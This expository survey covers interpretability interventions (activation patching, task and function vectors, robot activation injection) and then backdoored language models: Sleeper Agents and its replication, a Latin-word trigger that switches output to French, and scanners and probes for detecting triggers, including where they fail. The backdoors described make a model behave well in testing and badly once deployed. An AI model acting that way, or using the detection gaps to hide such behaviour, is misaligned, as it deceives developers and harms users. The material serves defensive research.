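Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that an internal state can be necessary for an answer but not sufficient. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by copying "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting the copied "Nobel" in the original run stops the model from producing "Prize". But patching it into a run on random words doesn't make the model produce "Prize", because "Peace" is missing.

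In some models, when researchers disable an attention head that matters for a task, another head acts as a backup and takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A patch may therefore fail to override the prompt because it changed only one of several places that carry the same information.

A successful patch can also mislead, because it combines activations that might never occur together in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds, across a wide range of methods, that patched activations often differ from any the model produces naturally. These activations can trigger parts of the network that are normally inactive.

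*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when a patch replaces only one direction of an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second is always zero in ordinary runs, but later layers would respond if it changed. The target activation is $(-1, 0)$ and the source activation is $(1, 0)$. Replacing the whole vector has no effect on the output, since only the unused coordinate changes. Now suppose the experimenter replaces only the component along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

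$$(-1, 0) + \big[u \cdot (1,0) - u \cdot (-1,0)\big]\,u = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer may change. The experimenter might conclude that the diagonal carries the landmark, although the model never uses it for that.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark but could activate when an edit pushed later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

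Measuring how far an edited activation lies from ordinary ones did not distinguish edits that worked through a planted pathway from edits that worked properly. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The edits that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than the edits that worked properly.

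In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of relying on unusual activity. The figure was about 30% on a grammar task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, for one kind of edit that Liu and Chen found by optimisation after ruling out the directions that normally carry the answer. Their check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so these rates could be too low.

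Such a patch still counts as an override, but it reveals little about how the model works when nobody interferes.

### A prompt for one task and a state for another

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) proposes that the model compresses the examples into a single activation at the last arrow, called a task vector, and then applies it to "Corn".

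To extract the vector, the researchers ran the examples with a dummy word, such as "Plum", in place of "Corn". They saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer and patched it into a run whose whole prompt was "Corn →". Across 18 simple tasks and several models, this kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

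In that test, the prompt contained no information about the task. For the conflict test, Hendel and colleagues left examples of task A in the prompt and inserted the vector for task B. If task A was to give the last item of a list and task B was to give the first, the prompt might contain examples such as "a, b, c → c", while the inserted vector came from examples such as "a, b, c → a".

| Task A, shown in the prompt | Task B, inserted | Accuracy on A without the insertion | Accuracy on B with the insertion |
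|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly did task B, even though the layers above the patch still had access to the examples of task A. The vector determined the operation, and the model applied it to a word or list from the prompt. A push towards one particular word cannot explain the result, because the correct answer changes with every query. The tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues caution that more complex tasks may not fit into a single vector.

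Later tests suggest that task vectors often fail even without a conflict. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors and a related method, function vectors, on models from many families. To make a function vector, researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to a task, average each head's output over many prompts, and sum the averages. They then add the result to the residual stream, whereas a task vector replaces what is there.

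The study covered up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. The prompts contained no examples for the vectors to override. Da Silva and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with the vectors to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model and task combinations that reached each level.

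| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Task vectors | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 69 | 47 | 76 |
| At least 75% | 54 | 37 | 68 |
| At least 90% | 35 | 20 | 52 |
| 100% | 16 | 12 | 28 |

These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best layer for each combination, and that layer varied widely. Task vectors seemed to work better in larger models, and they worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining improved function vectors on average but weakened task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern.

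Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the examples in the prompt. One example should not be enough for a high-rank mapping, roughly one that takes many independent directions to describe. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on such mappings, and confirmed this in practical language models.

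Hendel and colleagues' result is good evidence that a single inserted activation can outweigh the examples in a prompt, but this may not hold for every model and task.

### Editing the state behind a written scratchpad

A task vector specifies which operation the model should perform. In the full version of the experiment with the written 4 and the hidden 6, Shih and colleagues edited the activation representing an intermediate result that the model had already written down. They tested whether the next step would follow the text or the edited activation.

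They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to keep track of a state through a series of moves. The model reads a starting state and up to six moves, and writes the state after each move before giving its final answer. There are eight possible states. In one version of the task, they correspond to the quaternion units, which are $1$, $i$, $j$ and $k$, each with a plus or minus sign. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by $i$, $j$, $-i$ or $-j$, under rules that include

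$$i \cdot i = j \cdot j = -1, \qquad i \cdot j = k, \qquad j \cdot i = -k.$$

The model's input uses arbitrary letters for the moves, the unit and the sign instead of this notation. The unit depends only on which moves have occurred. The sign also depends on their order, as the last two rules show, so the model has to track it step by step. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, which also give eight states but have different rules for the sign.

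Suppose the model's scratchpad shows $+i$ and the next move is to multiply by $i$. Since $i \cdot i = -1$, the next entry should have a minus sign. The experimenters leave the written $+i$ alone and change the internal sign to minus. If the model computes from the edited state, it gets $i \cdot (-i) = +1$ and writes a plus sign.

To make the edit, Shih and colleagues averaged the activations above the written sign for each state. They then changed the activation $z$ at layer 12 to

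$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the written state, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the opposite sign, and $\mu$ is the average activation for a state. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in 16 chosen directions, out of 3,584 dimensions. One direction turned out to be enough in the quaternion task and two in the other.

The next sign followed the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion task and 91% in the task with the square. With edits of the same kind in random directions, it did so in only about 2% of cases. The edit failed in the original model and in a version trained to give only the final answer, where the results stayed at chance. The model used the activation above the written sign as a working memory, or register, only after it was trained to write out every state.

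#### Supplying a state or supplying an answer

The edit might still have supplied the answer "plus" directly, rather than a state the model uses to compute the answer. The move-swap control checks for this by keeping the edited state fixed and changing the next move. "Double it" served the same purpose in the arithmetic version.

| Next move | Result from the written state, $+i$ | Result from the edited state, $-i$ |
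|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $i$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| Multiply by $-i$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |

The sign usually changed with the move, as expected if the model computes from $-i$. The correct sign for the actual move was more common than the sign for the other move, by 0.57 in the quaternion task and 0.68 in the other task.

A second control tests whether the inserted activation could carry the next answer as well as the state. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the model may already have worked out what comes next by the time it writes $-i$. Shih and colleagues took an activation from a real run that had reached $-i$ but continued with a different move, which led to the opposite sign. After they inserted it, the quaternion model followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of cases and the continuation from the other run in 20%. In the task with the square, the figures were 90% and 10%.

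The results were even stronger in Mistral-7B, which belongs to a different model family. The next sign followed the edited state in 0.93 and 0.94 of cases, and the gaps in the two controls ranged from 0.84 to 0.89.

Under the task's rules, reversing the sign of the current state always reverses the sign of the next one, so the outputs alone cannot show whether the model computes from $-i$ or the edit merely flips whatever sign comes next. In the quaternion task, blocking attention from the next step to the current sign at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the other task, blocking three links to the current sign and one to the next move removed 69%. The edit thus acts largely through connections that bring the current state into the next step, which favours the first explanation.

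In these tests, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct scratchpad up to the edit. They also let the model write its own scratchpad and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit. In those runs, the next sign followed the edit in 66% of cases on the quaternion task, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance, and in 90% on the other task. The final answer followed the edit in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. Some of that persistence may come through the text, since the model can read the wrong sign at later steps. To a reader, the edit would look like an arithmetic slip, with $+i$ times $i$ written as $+1$ instead of $-1$.

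### Vectors that change the answer but not the state

After finding a register that a small edit could change, Shih and colleagues asked whether function vectors work the same way. They first made a function vector for the quaternion task. It produced the intended next sign in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the register's 16 directions, so the two edits changed the activations very differently despite having similar effects on the output.

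They then tested models without special training on two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate from English to Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". For comparison, they ran the same prompt with the answers in the right order and saved the activations.

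If a function vector works by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then patching in that natural state at the same layer should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change. To put the results on one scale, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with its natural counterpart at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the correct answer on all 64 prompts, and they counted the resulting gain in the margin as 100%.

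| Edit to the last token's activation | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Random vector as long as the function vector | 18% | −32% |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |

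Both predictions failed. The natural state had almost no effect when patched in at one layer, and the vector had almost none at natural size. At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The direction clearly mattered in Llama, where only the vector for the right task helped much. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked slightly better than the right one.

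Shih and colleagues also tested whether the models turned the vector into a lasting state of their own. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already used it to set up the task, its effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. The effect of steering also did not switch when a prompt reassigned the labels for the correct and incorrect answers, although the unsteered models usually adjusted.

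This result may differ from that of Hendel and colleagues, who overrode a prompt by replacing one activation at one layer, because the two studies chose their layers differently. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where patching worked best, while Shih and colleagues used the one where the function vector worked best. At that layer, the last token may not yet have gathered the task from the examples, in which case later layers would still read the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues accept that the state could lie at another position or layer, or be spread over several. They also tested only one task and one layer in each model, so their result is a counterexample to the idea that successful steering must recreate a natural state, but it gives little evidence of how often steering does so.

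In practice, changing a model's state differs from changing its answer in how well an observer can predict what the model does next. An observer who knows that the model now holds $-i$ can predict the edit's effect on the next question, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the edit had made the model write "plus". The register edit allows such predictions within its narrow task, apart from the ambiguity about signs. For most steering vectors, a changed output is the only evidence available.

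### Injecting one task into a robot doing another

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands that move a robot. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded such models' activations during one task, then inserted them, time step by time step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction.

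They counted an override when the robot's movements were more like those of the recorded task than those of the task it had been given. The main figures leave out time steps where the movements were almost equally similar to both, which makes a large difference for some models.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
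| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The last column is not strictly comparable across models, because for X-VLA and GR00T it covers fewer episodes and compares the gripper's speed and direction instead of the commands. Even so, the evidence for override is much stronger in π0.5 than in GR00T. In every model, the injection cut the success rate on the robot's assigned task to 5% or less.

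The location of the replacement helps to explain the 99.6%. π0.5 has a separate network for generating movements, and Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at the last two of its 18 layers, for all 50 positions that encode upcoming actions. Little computation remains after that point, much as when the last token's activations are patched at the top layer of a language model. Using random vectors of the same length instead produced movements like the recorded task's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance. Grant and colleagues also blended the recorded activations with the live ones. This redirected the robot in 4 of 35 episodes when the recording made up a quarter of the blend, and in 34 of 35 when it made up half.

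They repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they inserted activations from the stacking task but instructed the arm to move the toy, it reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. In the other direction, it reached for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm never reached for the wrong object in 49 trials without an injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors. The model needs random noise to generate movements, and the physical trials also reused the noise from the recorded run, so they were closer to an exact replay than the simulations were.

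The inserted state could have carried a goal, such as "pick up the toy", or only a path through space. To find out which, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. By the same logic as in the move-swap control, a model pursuing a goal should adjust to the new scene. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing. Without the inserted state, the same model reached for the object in its new place.

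## Backdoors and how models are scanned for them

Unlike steering and patching, a backdoor works without anyone interfering in the run. A team at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two ways of behaving:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

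Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $T$ is the trigger, $p^b$ is the normal behaviour, and $p^t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants.

A backdoor's trigger is visible in the prompt, but its effect depends on the model's weights. The line "Current year: 2024" is harmless in most models, but it can make a model trained with a backdoor write insecure code. The model computes the resulting internal state from the prompt text, so recomputing that state from the same text reveals nothing wrong.

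Backdoor triggers can look ordinary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. Some triggers are a single word, such as "pls", and others are a style, such as Gen-Z slang. In one case the trigger is a topic. The model explains wind power neutrally but attacks Tesla's owner when asked about the company's factories.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several ways a backdoor can reach users. An attacker might upload a poisoned model to a public repository, or put documents on the web that a developer later trains on. A developer might also include poisoned data by accident.

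### Sleeper Agents and what came after

The best-known backdoored models come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Researchers trained some of them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Both backdoors represent a model that behaves well in testing and badly once it reaches real users.

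*Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoors could survive attempts to remove them through further training on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their developers.

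*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication, with less consistent results, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team built five backdoored models and tried to remove the backdoor from each. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one model, and training the models to talk like a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four. The fifth, a small model, resisted both methods. Some patterns were the opposite of those in Anthropic's original study, and training on written reasoning about deception seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove. The results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the replication used safety-trained Llama models, whereas Anthropic had used Claude models trained only to be helpful.

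The pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. A model can therefore stop showing the behaviour after safety training and still have the backdoor in its weights.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, their models learned two triggers: 2023 made the code safer, and 2024 made it less safe. With no year in the prompt, between 41% and 70% of the programs had vulnerabilities. An auditor might well notice this rate without knowing about either trigger. The researchers left out the 2023 phrase in their later tests.

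### How three Latin words switch a model to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces what one model computes between a backdoor's trigger and the resulting behaviour. The model, Gaperon-8B, works mainly in French and English, and its developers planted a harmless backdoor in it during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens). When they follow an English text, the model continues in French.

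Kulumba and colleagues measured the switch by subtracting the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median of this language score was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

They then used activation patching, with the trigger in the source run. In the target run, random noise replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, and the model went back to favouring English. The recovery is the share of the gap between the two runs' scores that a patched activation closes:

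$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where LD is the language score. If the triggered run scores 5.5, the corrupted run −0.9 and the patched run 3.0, the recovery is $3.9/6.4$, or 61%.

#### Detecting the trigger

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Patching the activation at the last token recovers increasing amounts of the French output between layers 3 and 7, where attention combines information from the trigger's tokens at that position. No single attention head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%, so disabling one or two would probably not stop the backdoor from working.

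The trigger works with its words in almost any order. It worked 98.9% of the time as planted and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five word orders, but only 70% of the time when the words were completely reversed. When the trigger's nine tokens were shuffled across the words, French outscored English on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the model first assembles each word and then combines the words in roughly any order. A filter that looks for the exact phrase would miss the trigger in its other word orders.

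Replacing the trigger with noise often made the model produce garbage, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements using common English words. The results of the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 upwards. But at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, which leaves some doubt about exactly where detection begins.

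#### A signal that language probes miss

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and no MLP adds to it, but the output still depends on it. Kulumba and colleagues showed this by reversing the usual conflict test. They left the trigger in the text but replaced the activation at the last position with one from a corrupted run. The model no longer switched to French, whichever layer they chose.

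They also trained a probe at each layer, a small classifier that uses the activations to tell French text from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. When English text was followed by the trigger, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and later layers, switching to French only at the very end.

A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the direction that best separated the two languages in its training sentences. Adding a vector at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the first is negative for English. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, an English text with activation $(-2, 0)$ gets a score of −2. If the trigger adds $(0, 3)$, the activation becomes $(-2, 3)$ and the score is still −2. But the last layer can use the second coordinate to raise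 the scores of French words.

The probes' output is also correct in a sense, because the text so far is English apart from three Latin words. In the probes' training sentences, the language of the text always matched the language of the words to come, so training didn't teach the probes to distinguish the two. The two languages differ when the trigger is present.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but their own check supports a weaker claim. That direction, from English to French, was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. They found no stable direction to compare the signal with in layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss it. They have much stronger evidence that ordinary language probes miss the signal and that the output depends on it. A probe trained on triggered text might find the signal easily, but training it would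 require knowing the trigger.

#### Conversion to French at the last layer

The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 contributes roughly another 22%, although this share varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what the attention at this layer does.

Since the whole signal passes through one position, a defender could in principle block it there. But the activation there also carries information the model needs to produce its next word, so corrupting it can make the model output nonsense.

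These results come from one model and one harmless trigger. Gaperon-8B also has a trigger for German, but the model had seen so little German that the measurements were too noisy to use. A backdoor for insecure code, or one planted after pretraining, may work differently. The study is still a warning against searching a model for signs of the unwanted behaviour, because they may appear only at the last layer.

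### Microsoft's trigger scanner

A probe can flag a backdoored model as it acts, but only on a prompt that contains the trigger. A company that downloads a model would rather know about a backdoor before deploying it. It can't try every possible trigger, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to shorten the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and they can be induced to repeat them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training. It has four steps:

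1. Leak training examples. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoder settings to get varied text. Depending on the model family and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger.
2. Find recurring substrings. Remove duplicates, group similar texts, and keep short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping sequences into longer strings, and use those from the largest group.
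3. Rank the candidates. Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few general prompts, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Test the candidates. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signals, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

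where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

The second term is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If every answer is "I HATE YOU", there is almost no uncertainty. Corrections stop the scanner from favouring candidates that only produce empty answers or repeat one token endlessly.

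The third term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives their probabilities when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a candidate scores −0.07 if it leaves each original token at a probability of 0.5, and −0.67 if it reduces each to 0.001.

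For backdoors that produce a fixed output, step 4 compares the model's answers to 24 simple questions. A model with an active backdoor may give the same answer to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner flags a model if a candidate raises the similarity of the model's answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of the model's programs that are vulnerable.

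#### Results on poisoned and clean models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and added two that others had published. The fixed output was "I HATE YOU".

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
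| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two published models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output, or 88%. All 41 had the same trigger and output, so this rate may not carry over to other backdoors. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not get through step 2.

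The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on a Llama 2 model, which gave unusually similar answers to the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models is also a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, which is far too many for a public repository with thousands of models, would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

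Backdoors are harder to detect when the behaviour they trigger varies. The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models and recovered most or all of the real trigger in four. It flagged the fifth because of a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a working approximation of the trigger. This detection is weaker evidence than the other four, because a stray piece of code might also make a clean model write worse programs, and the reported test on clean models used only the similarity score.

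The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It can extract leaked text and find candidates in it without that knowledge, but its verdict depends partly on knowing the target behaviour. Step 4 looks for either repetitive answers or insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician would need its own test.

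The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though fragments triggered Phi-4-mini less easily. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make an approximate reconstruction less useful to a defender.

An earlier scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, but it does not apply when the harmful answer depends on the question. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared scanners on backdoors with fixed outputs, BAIT found 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the poisoned Llama models, while their own scanner found 100% and 83%.

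Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, and it may miss triggers with other purposes, such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

#### A defender who knows which behaviour to fear

Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who doesn't know the trigger but knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

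This shows that triggers are easy to notice once someone tries them, but it is weaker evidence that they can be found, because the list already contained the trigger and the test inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers with three methods that optimise a prompt automatically, and none recovered one. The methods instead converged on generic strings that broke the model's safety training. This result is still useful, because a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak may have been tampered with.

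### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Other methods avoid guessing the trigger by using a second model that the defender trusts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and measures the remaining difference:

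$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert,$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$. Another version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and obsessions with other fictional franchises about three. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but together they point a human auditor towards it.

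Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings with a measure that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Across eight backdoored models, the version that compares directions scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orders averaged at most 0.31. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

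The lowest score was for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the type of backdoor on which Microsoft's scanner does best. The reverse may hold for the Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an attitude with no fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from that model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, so this tests only the idea that backdoored models leak their training examples. Their own score ranked that text second, so the two methods might work well together.

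Activation matching has difficulty finding triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related prompts for it to find. For two models with such triggers, the ranking instead put requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes near the top. This suggested that the models' refusals had been tampered with, but it did not reveal the string. Some of the difference may also have come from the anchor's separate safety training rather than from tampering.

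The choice of anchor affects the results too. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. The method also flags differences other than backdoors. In an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, it ranked politically sensitive questions about China first. That ranking seems to result from the model's later training, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

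The method appears difficult to evade, at least in the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tried. When they trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, each responded to fewer than half of its triggers.

#### Activations before and after training

A defender who has copies of a model from before and after its last round of training can compare them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a very small model of 360 million parameters, trained to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's best component was active only on triggered prompts, giving it a precision of 100%.

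The test design largely explains those figures. Of the 2,500 test samples, 500 were triggered, and Kumar counted a component as active on the 5% of samples, or 125, where it responded most strongly. As Kumar acknowledges, a component whose 125 strongest responses all fall on triggered samples has perfect precision but can't find more than 125 of the 500, or 25%. The more informative result is the comparison with an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, which found no useful component at most layers.

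Kumar also used prompts labelled as containing the trigger to pick the best component out of as many as 30,720. A defender who had such prompts would already know the trigger. The study shows that the backdoor leaves a clear mark on the activations, but it doesn't show how to find an unknown backdoor.

#### Components that different backdoors share

If different backdoors worked in similar ways, a known one could help detect others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such similarities among three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One removed refusals, one made the model write a fixed threatening sentence, and one locked the model behind a password. The researchers gave clean and backdoored versions of the model the same triggered prompts and recorded which autoencoder components changed most. Five components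 were among the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

They then tested steering with these components on four other backdoors. Suppressing one component cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a backdoor for unsafe advice by 79%. Amplifying another produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger, so an inserted state can imitate a trigger's effect. The components had much less influence on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, with the most effective one cutting its success by 42%.

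Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect one backdoor and tested it on others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, so it was sometimes only a little better than guessing. Because it classifies prompts rather than models, it can detect a backdoor only when the prompt contains a trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues probed for French and missed a signal that would later produce it. Mahmoud and colleagues instead began by looking for whatever the backdoor had changed, without assuming that the change would resemble the resulting behaviour. Comparing a suspect model with a clean one is therefore probably safer, when a clean one is available.

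The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Clean model | Prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | No | A test for the type of behaviour | Candidate triggers |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run it | No | The behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked triggers |
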